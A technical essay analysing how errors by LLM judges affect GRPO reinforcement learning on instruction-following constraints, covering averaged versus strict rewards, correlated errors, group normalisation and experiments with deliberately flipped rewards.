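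Kohli's result suggests that much of what misleads a judge lies in the item it reads, since models from different companies misjudge the same ones. Rao and Callison-Burch found the same pattern with a judge of quite different design, TypeSafe's Jev, which returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no reasoning. They took 84 of its most confident mistakes on graded criteria and checked what the three language models had answered. In 96.0% of cases the language models gave the same wrong answer, against 50.3% expected if their errors had been independent. Some of these mistakes may be matters of opinion, since 72 of them came from datasets with several human raters, and the raters disagreed on 62 of those.

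Policies can also share errors with judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined language models that marked other models' answers to benchmark questions. A judge tended to accept a wrong answer when it would have given the same one, so judges overrated models weaker than themselves and, in some cases, models from their own provider. In constraint training, if a policy and its judge misinterpret "medically verified" in the same way, the judge may not correct the policy. This mistake recurs across responses, so it adds to the bias, and averaging over more constraints or more judges of the same kind would not remove it.

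### The strict reward magnifies false negatives

Averaging looks better when compared with the strict reward, under which a perfect response needs K correct verdicts in a row. With an FNR of 0.1 and independent errors, its chance of being paid is

$$(1-\mathrm{FNR})^K=0.9^{13}\approx 0.25$$

If a reward required the judge to pass every constraint, a perfect response would have a 59% chance of earning it with five constraints and about a 40% chance with 8.6, RECAST's average number of judged constraints. With more constraints, three perfect responses in four would get nothing. The constraint reward averages over constraints instead, so it gives a perfect response 0.9 on average, with modest scatter.

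One strength of the strict reward is that near misses seldom receive it. A response that violates one of 13 constraints gets the full reward only if the judge overlooks the violation and passes the other twelve, which happens about 2.8% of the time. A perfect response is nine times as likely to get the full reward. Under the constraint reward, the expected values are close, at 0.90 for the perfect response and 0.84 for the near miss.

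Correlated judge errors make the average reward noisier, but they let more perfect responses pass under the strict reward, because the false negatives are concentrated in fewer responses. If the judge's false negatives on a response always occurred together, a perfect response would pass 90% of the time instead of 25%.

When a policy rarely meets every constraint, the strict reward is zero for nearly all rollouts, so GRPO has no reward differences to learn from. This problem is more basic than noise. Even GPT-4o rarely met all of fifteen constraints, so a much smaller model would seldom deserve the strict reward. Guo and colleagues train on the average, but they evaluate the finished models mainly by a strict measure, the share of instructions for which a response meets every constraint.

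### The price is credit for incomplete responses

That difference between the training reward and the final measure causes error even when the judge makes no mistakes. A response that meets 12 of 13 constraints gets a reward of 0.92 in training but fails the evaluation. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) works out when the reduction in noise outweighs this error.

They take strict success as the goal. Let S be 1 if a response truly meets every constraint and 0 otherwise. The *relaxation gap* is the true share satisfied minus S:

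$$\Delta=s-S$$

It is zero for a perfect response and 12/13 for one that misses a single constraint. The ideal policy update would use S as the reward. Dash and colleagues compare two imperfect substitutes for S. One is the constraint reward, which is the average of K verdicts on separate constraints. The other is a single yes or no from a *holistic* judge, which reads the whole response against the whole instruction. The strict reward, by contrast, combines K separate verdicts.

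Their Proposition 1 concerns noise alone. If the verdicts are independent once the instruction and response are fixed, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(R\mid x,y)\le\frac{1}{4K}$$

The 4 comes from the noisiest possible verdict, a coin flip, whose variance is 1/4. For K = 13 the limit is 0.019, compared with 0.0069 for the judge with 10% error rates. The variance of the policy update has the same limit, multiplied by the squared length of the gradient, which is fixed for a given response. Dash and colleagues call the independence assumption idealised and say that positively correlated errors reduce the gain from averaging.

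Theorem 1 adds the bias. It keeps the independence assumption and also requires all errors to be random, with the same FPR and FNR for every constraint. Dash and colleagues measure how far each substitute's update lies from the ideal one by the mean squared error, which is the squared bias plus the variance. They show that averaging does at least as well as the holistic judge in either of two cases:

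- The response meets every constraint, and the judge's FNR on single constraints is no higher than the holistic judge's FNR.
- The response violates at least one constraint, and

$$(\mathrm{FPR}+J\Delta)^2+\frac{1}{4K}\le \mathrm{FPR}_{\mathrm{holistic}}$$

In the inequality, the correct reward for a failed response is zero. The holistic judge gives such a response a reward of 1 with probability FPR_holistic, so its mean squared error is exactly that probability. The average gives an expected reward of FPR + JΔ, all of which is error under the strict goal. The square of this is the bias term in its mean squared error, and noise adds at most 1/(4K).

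K appears only in the noise term, so if the squared bias alone exceeds FPR_holistic, the average gives the worse update for every finite K (Corollary 3). Suppose both error rates on single constraints are 0.1 and a response meets 12 of 13. Its expected reward is 0.84, which gives a squared bias of 0.84² = 0.70. The average would be closer to the ideal only if the holistic judge wrongly passed more than 70% of such responses. A longer list with the same share of constraints satisfied would give the same result.

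Dash and colleagues measured the relevant error rates for two open-weight judges, using constraints that a program can check.

| Judge | FPR, single constraints | FNR, single constraints | FPR, holistic | FNR, holistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 28.3% | 12.7% | 33.8% | 52.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 28.8% | 14.0% | 29.1% | 44.8% |

Averaging does much better on perfect responses, since the holistic judges rejected about half of them. Dash and colleagues caution that the holistic FNR may be overstated, because a holistic judge can reject a response for faulty content that the program doesn't check.

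With the smaller judge's rates, however, Corollary 3 shows that averaging gives the worse update whenever a failed response meets more than about half of its constraints. For the larger judge, the threshold is about 44%.

Dash and colleagues also report that 81.5% of the responses they sampled met a simpler condition, under which averaging has no more bias than the holistic judge. That sounds reassuring for averaging. But for a failed response, the condition is

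$$J\Delta\le \mathrm{FPR}_{\mathrm{holistic}}-\mathrm{FPR}$$

With the measured rates, a failed response qualifies only if it meets at most 9% of its constraints under the smaller judge, or 0.5% under the larger one. So the 81.5% must be almost all perfect responses and near-total failures. Such responses are common when a prompt has one or two constraints. With RECAST's thirteen constraints, most responses meet many and miss a few, and the theorem does not show that averaging helps for these responses.

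The number of constraints hardly matters. At these error rates, averaging over two constraints already beats a holistic judgment when a failed response meets the simpler condition, but averaging over any number won't beat it when the response's squared bias exceeds the holistic FPR.

Averaging can still be the right choice for RECAST. The theorem evaluates one update on one response against a strict goal, and it counts any undeserved reward as error, even the part that all rollouts in a group share and that GRPO subtracts. If every rollout in a group fails, the ideal strict reward gives them all the same score, while partial credit still favours the one that came closest. Dash and colleagues describe partial credit as a relaxation that may make training easier but introduces bias, and they use it in their own training runs. If each additional constraint has value in itself, the share satisfied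 is the right target and the relaxation gap isn't an error. For example, a resident who gets a flood letter with good advice and one stray informal sentence has most of what the instruction asked for. The remaining error is then the judge's own bias and any correlated noise that averaging hasn't removed.

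## Does the benefit of averaging survive GRPO's comparison within a group?

When the judge's errors are independent, averaging over 13 constraints cuts the standard deviation of the noise in a reward from 0.3 to about 0.083. But GRPO standardises rewards within each group, so multiplying every reward in a group by ten would not change the advantages. The effect of noise on training therefore depends on its size relative to the real differences between rollouts, and averaging shrinks those differences too.

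### Real differences shrink as fast as the noise

No published paper appears to state the following result, but it takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose the policy meets each constraint with probability q, and meeting one constraint makes it no likelier to meet another. Across rollouts, the true share satisfied then has variance q(1 − q)/K. The expected reward rises by J times any increase in that share, so the part of the reward's variance that reflects true quality (the *signal*) is J²q(1 − q)/K. The noise variance is σ²/K, as before. Their ratio is

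$$\frac{\text{signal variance}}{\text{noise variance}}=\frac{J^2q(1-q)/K}{\sigma^2/K}=\frac{J^2q(1-q)}{\sigma^2}$$

The number of constraints, K, cancels out of the ratio of variance from real differences to variance from judge errors. If both error rates are 0.1 and the policy meets 80% of its constraints, the ratio is 1.14, so real differences make up 53% of the variance in reward and judge errors the other 47%. These shares are the same whether the instruction has one constraint, thirteen or a hundred, so longer lists make the comparison within a group neither more nor less reliable.

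The ratio does depend on how good the policy is. The table uses the same judge throughout.

| Share of constraints the policy meets | Signal-to-noise ratio | Share of reward variance that is real |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.78 | 64% |
| 80% | 1.14 | 53% |
| 95% | 0.34 | 25% |
| 99% | 0.07 | 7% |

As the policy improves, its rollouts differ less while the judge's error rate stays the same, so the training signal gets worse.

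Combining many constraints into one reward can weaken the training signal for any one of them more than judge errors do. Suppose training is meant to teach a formal tone, one of 13 constraints. Even with a perfect judge, the correlation between a rollout's reward and its success on tone is only 1/√13, or 0.28, because the other twelve constraints also affect the reward. If the judge has 10% error rates and the policy meets 80% of its constraints, the correlation falls to 0.20.

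### How often the worse response comes out ahead

Two responses to the same instruction make this more concrete. Let one of them meet d more constraints than the other. The expected difference in reward is Jd/K, and the difference has a variance of 2σ²/K, because both rewards are noisy. If the noise is roughly normal, the chance that the worse response scores higher is

$$P(\text{wrong order})=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{J\,d}{\sqrt{2K\sigma^2}}\right)$$

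where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table uses error rates of 0.1. Its last column assumes a correlation of 0.2 between the judge's errors on the same response, which the essay-grading evidence made a plausible guess.

| Constraints (K) | Gap (d) | Wrong order, independent errors | Wrong order, correlated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 28% | 36% |
| 100 | 1 | 43% | 48% |
| 100 | 10 | 3% | 34% |

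With a hundred constraints, a judge that is right nine times in ten orders two responses that are one constraint apart only a little better than a coin toss would. (Scores come in whole numbers of yeses, so some pairs tie. At K = 10, the exact figures are 16% reversals and 24% ties, and the normal approximation in effect counts half the ties as wrong.)

The 3% in the bottom row supports averaging only if the gap between rollouts grows in proportion to the number of constraints, K. If rollouts meet constraints independently, the typical gap grows only with the square root of K. For a policy that meets 80% of its constraints, that gap (one standard deviation) is 1.8 constraints at K = 10 and 5.7 at K = 100. In both cases, the judge puts two rollouts that far apart in the wrong order 14% of the time.

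### When longer lists do help

Rollouts probably don't meet constraints independently. A policy that takes the flood letter to be for officials rather than residents may miss on tone, advice and example all at once, while another rollout gets all three right. Let ρ be the correlation, across rollouts for one instruction, between meeting any two constraints, and let r be the correlation between the judge's errors. Then

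$$\frac{\text{signal variance}}{\text{noise variance}}=\frac{J^2q(1-q)}{\sigma^2}\times\frac{1+(K-1)\rho}{1+(K-1)r}$$

With 13 constraints, a ρ of 0.2 and independent errors, the ratio rises from 1.14 to 3.9, and real differences make up 79% of the variance. Guo and colleagues' averaging argument works in this case. If r is also 0.2, the gain disappears, and if r is larger than ρ, a longer list makes the comparison worse. The argument therefore requires the policy's successes to be more strongly correlated than the judge's errors, and weakly correlated judge errors alone are not enough. Guo and colleagues measured neither correlation.

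Constraints that every rollout meets also lower the signal-to-noise ratio. Suppose the policy always meets ten of the 13 constraints and meets each of the other three half the time. Judging only those three would give a ratio of 1.78. Averaging over all 13 would reduce it to 0.41, because the other ten add judge errors but no real differences between rollouts. A rule-based check, such as a word count, adds no noise when every rollout passes it.

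*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published analysis to this one. It splits the reward difference between two responses into three parts: a base signal proportional to the gap in constraints met, a term for how unevenly the judge discriminates across criteria, and a residual from the judge's scatter. For yes/no verdicts, the base signal is the average J times d/K, as above. The uneven term can help or hurt, depending on whether the better response meets the criteria the judge assesses more accurately.

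In one of their test sets, each prompt has 16 criteria and a group of six real responses chosen to cover a range of quality. Mistral-7B's yes/no verdicts put 73.8% of response pairs in the right order, and those of the stronger Qwen3.6-27B put 88.7% in the right order. However, Mistral's verdicts ordered every pair correctly in only 2.3% of groups, and Qwen's in 17.2%. The labels used to judge these rankings come from a model-based review, so they also contain errors.

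Ties count as failures in these figures and account for many of the failures. When Fan and colleagues replaced each verdict with a score for how much more likely the judge was to answer yes than no, the same two models ranked 86.3% and 93.4% of pairs correctly. Rounding the judges' outputs to yes or no had discarded information about which response was better. This counts against Guo and colleagues' preference for binary verdicts. A yes or no may be easier to get right than a grade, but GRPO depends on distinguishing between similar responses.

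### Groups in which every rollout is equally good

The signal-to-noise ratio is worst when the letters in a group don't really differ. Suppose all four flood letters meet all five constraints, but the judge wrongly fails one of them on tone. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.8, with a mean of 0.95 and a standard deviation of about 0.087. The three letters judged correctly get advantages of +0.58, and the misjudged one gets −1.73. GRPO therefore pushes the policy away from a faultless letter harder than it did from letter D in the original example, which broke three constraints and got −1.34.

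When all the rollouts in a group are equally good, a perfect judge gives them equal rewards and the group has no effect on the policy. If the judge's mistakes make the rewards differ, GRPO divides by their standard deviation, which scales even small differences up to a full-sized update, and this update consists entirely of error. In RECAST's setting, a judge with a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.1 would make about 14 mistakes on a group of faultless rollouts, so they would rarely all get the same reward.

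If those 14 mistakes are random, their effects tend to cancel over many groups. If they depend on something in the text, such as length or a friendly closing line, they all push training in the same direction, and there is no real difference in quality to counteract them.

*RAGEN-2* (2026), a paper on training models as agents, formalizes this problem by deriving a lower bound on the error in GRPO's estimate of the update for one prompt. Other things being equal, the bound is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards, so prompts whose rollouts all score alike produce the noisiest updates.

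### What changes without the division

Dr. GRPO subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by its standard deviation. The wrongly failed letter then gets −0.15 and letter D gets −0.30, which at least puts them in the right order of severity. By Bay and Yearick's formula for a single yes/no reward, such as the strict reward, the GRPO update is proportional to the group's standard deviation. It follows that without the division, the update is proportional to the square of the standard deviation. If the judge wrongly fails one of sixteen perfect rollouts, the standard deviation is 0.24, so dropping the division cuts this mistaken update to about a quarter of its size, while the update from an evenly split group is halved.

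The judge's noise remains. With a perfect judge and without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, updates would shrink as the policy approached perfection, because the spread of rewards would fall by three quarters as the share of constraints met rose from 80% to 99%. With error rates of 0.1, the spread falls by only about 30%, and nearly all of the spread left at 99% is judge error.

Experiments have given mixed results on whether it helps to stop dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) models the reward as true quality plus noise and predicts that dividing hurts when responses are close in quality and the reward is noisy. In its experiments, removing the division improved both the quality and the variety of responses when the reward came from a learned model, but made little difference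 when the reward was sparse and noise-free.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct formatting. Without the division, the model learned to make correct calls equally well, but its formatting did not improve. Programs computed both rewards, however, so the experiment provides little evidence about noisy judges. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) also defends the division, on the grounds that it gives more weight to prompts with consistent rewards and makes training more stable. A nearly unanimous group is informative when the checker is exact, but when the checker is an LLM judge, the few dissenting verdicts may be mistakes.

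### Normalising each constraint separately

Liu and colleagues propose a different change, called GDPO. GRPO adds up the rewards and then standardises the total, which can hide differences. For example, if a group has two rollouts and one gets neither of two yes/no rewards, the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71 whether the other gets one reward or both. GDPO standardises each reward within the group before adding them, which gives −1.41 and +1.41 when the other rollout gets both. It then rescales the totals across the whole batch.

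GDPO seems well suited to constraint lists, but it doesn't recover everything Liu and colleagues say it does. In their example, two rollouts earn only the first reward and a third earns only the second. All three totals are 1, so GRPO gives every rollout zero advantage, and they say GDPO would give non-zero advantages. It does for each reward separately, but the two sets of advantages are equal and opposite, so they cancel when added. The same would happen with four flood letters that each break a different constraint.

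Noise is the larger worry when each constraint is standardised before averaging. If all 16 rollouts in a group meet a constraint and the judge wrongly fails one, that rollout's standardised score for the constraint is −3.87. On a constraint that half the rollouts meet, correct verdicts score only +1 or −1, so one error on a settled constraint outweighs three correct verdicts on contested ones. In the earlier example with ten settled constraints and three contested ones, real differences make up about 29% of the variance under a plain average, but about 17% if each constraint is standardised first.

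Fan and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they used true labels to rescale each criterion's scores so that meeting any criterion was worth the same reward. For Qwen3.6-27B's continuous scores on the 16-criterion prompts, the share of groups ranked fully in the correct order fell from 37.0% to 22.0%. Where the judge only weakly separates met from unmet criteria, the rescaling divides by a small number and magnifies the noise. For yes/no verdicts, rescaling changed this share by less than one percentage point in either direction.

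Several teams have built versions for rubrics, and some include safeguards:

- Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation*, standardise every criterion within the group but switch off those on which the judge is unreliable or the scores hardly vary.
- *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) first combines related criteria into broader dimensions and standardises those, which averages away some of the noise before the rescaling can magnify it.
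- *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) stretches each criterion's scores to separate the responses, but prevents a group that fails an essential criterion throughout from being stretched to full credit.
- *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) works on instruction following and scores each token against each constraint. That addresses the problem of letter B's surplus words, which a single reward per response can't penalise separately.

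A switch like the one Huang and colleagues use matters most for judged constraints, because it removes the settled ones that would otherwise contribute only errors. It can't catch all of them, because if every rollout meets a constraint but the judge wrongly fails a random third of them, the constraint looks just like a contested one.

### Errors the whole group shares

Some judge errors don't change the ranking because they affect every rollout equally. If the judge approves "convey nostalgia" for every letter, the constraint has no effect on training. The policy doesn't get better at conveying nostalgia, and may get worse if other constraints conflict with it, but the verdicts on those other constraints are as informative as before.

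A judge can also get a constraint backwards. Given "do not mention evacuation", it might answer yes because the letter mentions evacuation. J is then negative for that constraint, and training rewards the policy for breaking it. Subtracting the group mean doesn't remove this error, because rollouts that mention evacuation still score higher than those that don't.

The noise discussed so far comes from errors that vary from one response to the next. Neither accuracy nor J distinguishes these from errors shared by the whole group. Suppose the policy meets a constraint half the time. A judge that always answers yes and a judge that tosses a coin are both right 50% of the time, and both have a J of 0. But the always-yes judge adds no noise to the comparison, while the coin-tossing judge adds the maximum possible.

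A J measured on a benchmark can also mislead because most benchmarks mix responses to many instructions, whereas GRPO compares responses to a single instruction. A judge might score well overall by failing most responses on hard constraints and passing most on easy ones, yet be unable to tell which of 16 similar letters is formal. Fan and colleagues estimated the judge's discrimination separately within each group. For Mistral-7B's yes/no verdicts on one dataset, it averaged 0.71 with a standard deviation of 0.37 across criteria. Each estimate uses only a handful of responses, so chance explains some of the spread, but the usable signal must still be far from the average for many criteria.

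### Four ways to be wrong 10% of the time

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) varied this directly while training models to write short Python programs. Each problem came with three tests, and the reward was the share of tests passed, which makes it a constraint reward with K = 3. Running the tests gave exact verdicts, which the researchers could then corrupt in controlled ways. They trained on 374 problems using GRPO with 16 rollouts per group, and evaluated on 90 others with uncorrupted tests.

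They compared four patterns of error, all of which reverse 10% of verdicts on average and change a response's expected reward in the same way. Each score is the highest share of tests that the model passed during training.

| What gets reversed | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean rewards) | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| Single verdicts | 0.854 | 0.875 |
| All three verdicts on one rollout | 0.864 | 0.866 |
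| One test's verdicts for the whole group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| Every verdict in the group | 0.891 | 0.900 |

Before training, Qwen3 8B scored 0.487 and GLM4 9B scored 0.609, so every trained version improved a great deal. In both models, errors that differed between rollouts lowered the final score by about three to five percentage points, while errors shared by the group lowered it by about one point or less. These results come from few training runs, with two per noisy setting for Qwen3 8B (six for the last row) and one for GLM4 9B (three for the last row).

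Plesner and colleagues explain why reversing every verdict in a group does so little damage. Each advantage in that group changes sign but keeps its size. One group in ten trains the model in the wrong direction and the other nine have no noise, so on average 80% of the correct advantage remains. The reversal also leaves uniform groups uniform, which may matter just as much. If all 16 programs pass all three tests, reversing every verdict gives them all zero, and GRPO makes no update. When single verdicts flip at random, more than 99% of such groups acquire false differences, and when whole rollouts flip, about 81% do. Such groups probably became common as the models improved. Plesner and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

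The results are less clear for correlated errors within one response. Reversing all three verdicts on a rollout creates three times the variance of reversing them separately, so it should do more harm. It did for GLM4 9B but not for Qwen3 8B, and with so few runs neither difference is strong evidence. Reversing verdicts separately also affects more rollouts (27% instead of 10%), though each less severely.

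#### How much noise before performance drops?

Plesner and colleagues then raised the noise rate, but only for the pattern that reverses every verdict in a group. Each score below is the average of two fixed evaluations late in training, which avoids picking a score from each run that was high by chance.

| Groups reversed | Runs | Qwen3 8B score | Difference from clean, in points (95% interval) |
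|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 0.890 | |
| 10% | 6 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 20% | 4 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 30% | 4 | 0.870 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40% | 4 | 0.806 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |
| 50% | 4 | 0.355 | −53.5 (−107.3 to +0.3) |

At 20% noise the average loss is tiny, although the interval includes a loss of nearly three points. The intervals reflect variation between runs on the same 90 problems, not the uncertainty from the choice of problems. At 50% the test results carry no information, but the model still received some from a penalty for answers without a code block, because the noise didn't affect that penalty.

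In this table, GRPO tolerates a judge with 20% errors only when the errors follow the mildest pattern in the comparison. Qwen3 8B's best score was 0.880 when 30% of groups were reversed, but 0.854 when only 10% of single verdicts were reversed. An LLM judge that reads each response separately will make many errors of this second, more damaging kind. Plesner and colleagues also drew new noise each time a problem came up, so no error lasted long enough for the model to exploit it.

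Their checks in other settings add little evidence. On multiple-choice science questions, Qwen3 8B scored 0.600 with clean rewards, 0.604 with 5% noise and 0.603 with 30% noise. This test used a different training algorithm and only one run per noise level. On the programming task, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.658 with clean rewards and between 0.643 and 0.678 with noisy rewards, with one run per noisy setting.

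#### Language models in place of the tests

To get more realistic errors, Plesner and colleagues had language models predict, without running any code, whether each program would pass each test. Qwen3 8B's best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. The larger judge lowered the score by about three points and the smaller one by about twenty, which is far more than any of the artificial patterns did at 10%.

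Both judges recognised more than 90% of the passes, so their FNR was low. The smaller judge approved much more failing code, and the policy trained with it earned a higher training reward than the other policy but wrote worse programs. An earlier version of the paper concluded that false positives do more harm than false negatives, and advised developers to favour *precision* (the share of yes verdicts that are correct) over *recall* (the share of satisfied tests that the judge recognises).

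The latest version withdraws this advice. Plesner and colleagues trained one model with each judge, and the judges differ in more than precision. They also measured each judge's precision on the output of the policy trained with it. Precision depends on how often the policy is right, so a policy that writes worse code lowers its judge's precision.

The experiments also covered 25 combinations of false positive and false negative rates, but they could not show whether false positives do more harm than false negatives, because the design applied each kind of error to a whole group at once. If only the false positives occur, every failed test becomes a pass and all the rollouts tie at 1, and if only the false negatives occur, they all tie at 0. GRPO makes no update in either case, so swapping the two rates doesn't change what the model can learn from, apart from the formatting penalty.

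## Why does GRPO keep learning when errors are random, and where does that stop?

The models that Plesner and colleagues trained on noisy rewards still improved a great deal, even though the judge's noise within one group can be about as large as the real differences between rollouts. This is possible because training adds up the updates from many groups. Random errors shrink the average update, since meeting a constraint raises its expected verdict by J instead of 1. They also scatter individual updates around that average, but in no preferred direction, so the scatter largely cancels. Over N rollouts, the signal grows in proportion to N and the scatter only in proportion to √N.

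In RECAST, Guo and colleagues used a batch size of 512 and 16 responses per prompt. If the batch size counts prompts, each training step has 8,192 responses and, at an average of 8.6 judged constraints per response, about 70,000 judgments. A judge that errs one time in ten would get about 7,000 of them wrong.

Suppose one instruction in ten asks for a formal tone. In the earlier example with 13 constraints and 10% error rates, the correlation between a rollout's reward and its success on tone was 0.20. In a single group of 16, the push toward formality is only 0.8 times as large as the random variation (0.20 × √16), and the update goes in the wrong direction about one time in five. Across the 819 rollouts in the batch that have a tone constraint, the push is 5.7 times as large as the variation, so an update in the wrong direction is very unlikely. A perfect judge would raise that ratio to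 7.9, so the judge's errors do about as much harm here as cutting the batch nearly in half. If the batch size of 512 counts responses rather than prompts, a step has only about 4,400 judged constraints, and reaching the same certainty takes sixteen steps.

Systematic errors don't cancel in this way. They accumulate at the same pace as the signal.

### How the share of bad responses changes

Rad and colleagues worked out in four steps where training with random errors leads. They consider one prompt and a single yes/no reward, like the strict reward. Each response is either good or bad, and p is the probability that the policy writes a bad one.

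1. A good response gets a yes with probability 1 − FNR and a bad one with probability FPR, so good responses earn J more on average.
2. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ_R, which includes both real differences and judge errors. The expected advantages of good and bad responses therefore differ by

$$\frac{J}{\sigma_R},\qquad \sigma_R=\sqrt{\bar R(1-\bar R)},\qquad \bar R=(1-\mathrm{FNR})-J\,p$$

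3. The update acts on the log-odds of a bad response, log(p/(1 − p)). Averaging the advantage times the gradient over good and bad responses gives a push of −p(1 − p)J/σ_R. The factor p(1 − p) is small when nearly all responses are good or nearly all are bad, because the policy then has few contrasts to learn from.
4. A small change in the log-odds changes p by p(1 − p) times as much.

With η as the learning rate, the share of bad responses changes at the rate

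$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma_R}\,\bigl[p(1-p)\bigr]^2$$

Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction. If J is positive, bad responses die out. If it is zero, p only drifts, with no consistent direction. If it is negative, bad responses take over. Rad and colleagues describe the first case as "rate, not fate", meaning that noise slows learning but doesn't change where it ends. They estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps.

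That estimate is too optimistic for the last stretch of training. For a judge with 10% error rates both ways, J is 0.8, which suggests a delay of 25%. But solving the equation shows that training takes 1.5 times as long as with a perfect judge to reduce bad responses from 50% to 5%, and 2.3 times as long to reduce them to 1%. With a perfect judge, σ_R shrinks toward zero as the policy improves, so GRPO magnifies the few reward differences that remain. False negatives keep σ_R well above zero, which limits this magnification. Late in training, the share of bad responses, p, falls in proportion to 1/t² without false negatives but only 1/t with them. Cutting p to a hundredth of its value therefore multiplies the training time by about 100 with false negatives, compared with 10 without them.

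The derivation rests on several assumptions:

- All good responses have the same chance of a yes, and so do all bad ones. A bad response that fools the judge more often than others breaks the model.
- The policy already writes some good responses. If p starts at 1, GRPO has nothing to reinforce and p stays there.
- The group is very large and the learning rate small. With 8 or 16 rollouts, the real path wanders around the one that the equation describes.
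- Training on one prompt doesn't affect the others, although in a real model all prompts share the same weights.
- No penalty holds the policy near its starting point, and training can go on as long as necessary.

### How slower learning becomes a worse result

Real training seldom meets the last of these conditions. Guo and colleagues stopped after 200 steps. In the example above, by the time training with a perfect judge has reduced bad responses from 50% to 1%, training with a judge that is wrong 10% of the time has reduced them to nearly 3%. If training stops then, the slower learning results in a lower final score.

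A KL penalty, the standard way to keep a policy close to its reference copy, makes the loss permanent. Its pull grows as p moves away from the reference value p_ref, until it balances the push from the reward. With constants folded into η, Rad and colleagues' balance point p* satisfies

$$\beta\left[\log\frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}}{1-p_{\mathrm{ref}}}-\log\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}\right]=\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma_R}\,p^*(1-p^*)$$

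where β is the strength of the penalty. A lower J weakens the right-hand side, so the balance point lies closer to where training began. Suppose the policy starts with 50% bad responses, and β is such that a perfect judge would bring it to 10%. The judge with 10% error rates would bring it to about 15%, and extra steps would not change that. The penalty also has a benefit, since it stops the policy from collapsing completely if J is negative.

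*Noise-corrected GRPO* used a fixed number of passes through the data and a KL penalty. Gupta and Joshi report that random flips in that study lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending heavily on the model. The training also lacked the usual limit on how far one update can move a token's probability. Restoring the limit raised the noisy baseline by about six points, so the setup explains part of the loss.

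### Testing the threshold on code

To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs. They used 10,239 training problems, 8 rollouts per problem and no KL penalty, and ran each setting five times for 1,410 steps. Unit tests decided whether each program was correct, and the researchers then randomly flipped some of the verdicts, rollout by rollout. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of the 594 validation problems on the first attempt.

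| J | FPR | FNR | Problems solved after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% | −12.6 |

The direction of learning changes at J = 0, as predicted. At J = 0.7, the model gained 73% as much as it did with clean rewards. No noisy run had caught up with clean training when training ended, and Rad and colleagues say they are agnostic about the final level, so whether noisy training would eventually catch up remains open.

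The collapse at J = −0.1 is much larger than the equation implies. At the model's starting accuracy, p should change only about a fifteenth as fast as with clean rewards. Rad and colleagues suggest that responses may have grown longer as the model got worse. Responses over the length limit score zero, so longer responses would have added false negatives and lowered J further.

The two runs at J = 0.3 show that J alone doesn't determine the speed of learning, because the model gained more when all the errors were false negatives than when all were false positives. Rad and colleagues say this supports their late-training rates, but those rates predict the opposite, because p falls faster when there are no false negatives. The result makes sense early in training, when most responses are bad. False positives then reward many bad responses and raise σ_R, while false negatives affect only the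 few good ones. At 12.8% accuracy, the equation gives the run with only false negatives 2.3 times the speed of the run with only false positives. At least for errors that the policy can't exploit, false positives slow learning more until half the responses are good, and false negatives slow it more after that.

### Flipping the reward for whole questions

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) show in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* that training can tolerate frequent random reward errors. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems and reversed the rewards of every rollout for a randomly chosen share of questions. With rewards reversed for 40% of questions, accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose from 5% to a peak of 72.02%, against 75.85% with clean rewards. At 50%, where J is zero, training collapsed.

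Llama-3.1-8B did far worse. With rewards reversed on 30% of questions, its accuracy on MATH-500 fell to zero, although the equation predicts slow improvement at J = 0.4. Guo and colleagues trained the same two base models, but Llama's failure on maths doesn't show that it would fail on constraints. In Plesner and colleagues' programming experiments, Llama 3.1 8B learned about as well with noisy rewards as with clean ones.

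The training algorithm may have contributed to the collapse. Lv and colleagues used PPO, which compares each response's reward with a prediction from a second model, the critic, rather than with the rewards of other responses in its group. If all the answers to a question are wrong and the reward is reversed, GRPO makes no update because the rewards are equal, but PPO can reinforce all the wrong answers. A model that is weak at maths produces many such groups and few correct answers to outweigh them, and this setup had no KL penalty to keep the model close to its starting point. Lv and colleagues, however, attribute the difference to Llama's weaker reasoning.

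Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for whole questions because they expected that flipping them for single responses would only slow training and have little effect on the final score. Plesner and colleagues found the opposite under GRPO, so the 40% figure shouldn't be used as an error tolerance for an LLM judge that judges each response separately.

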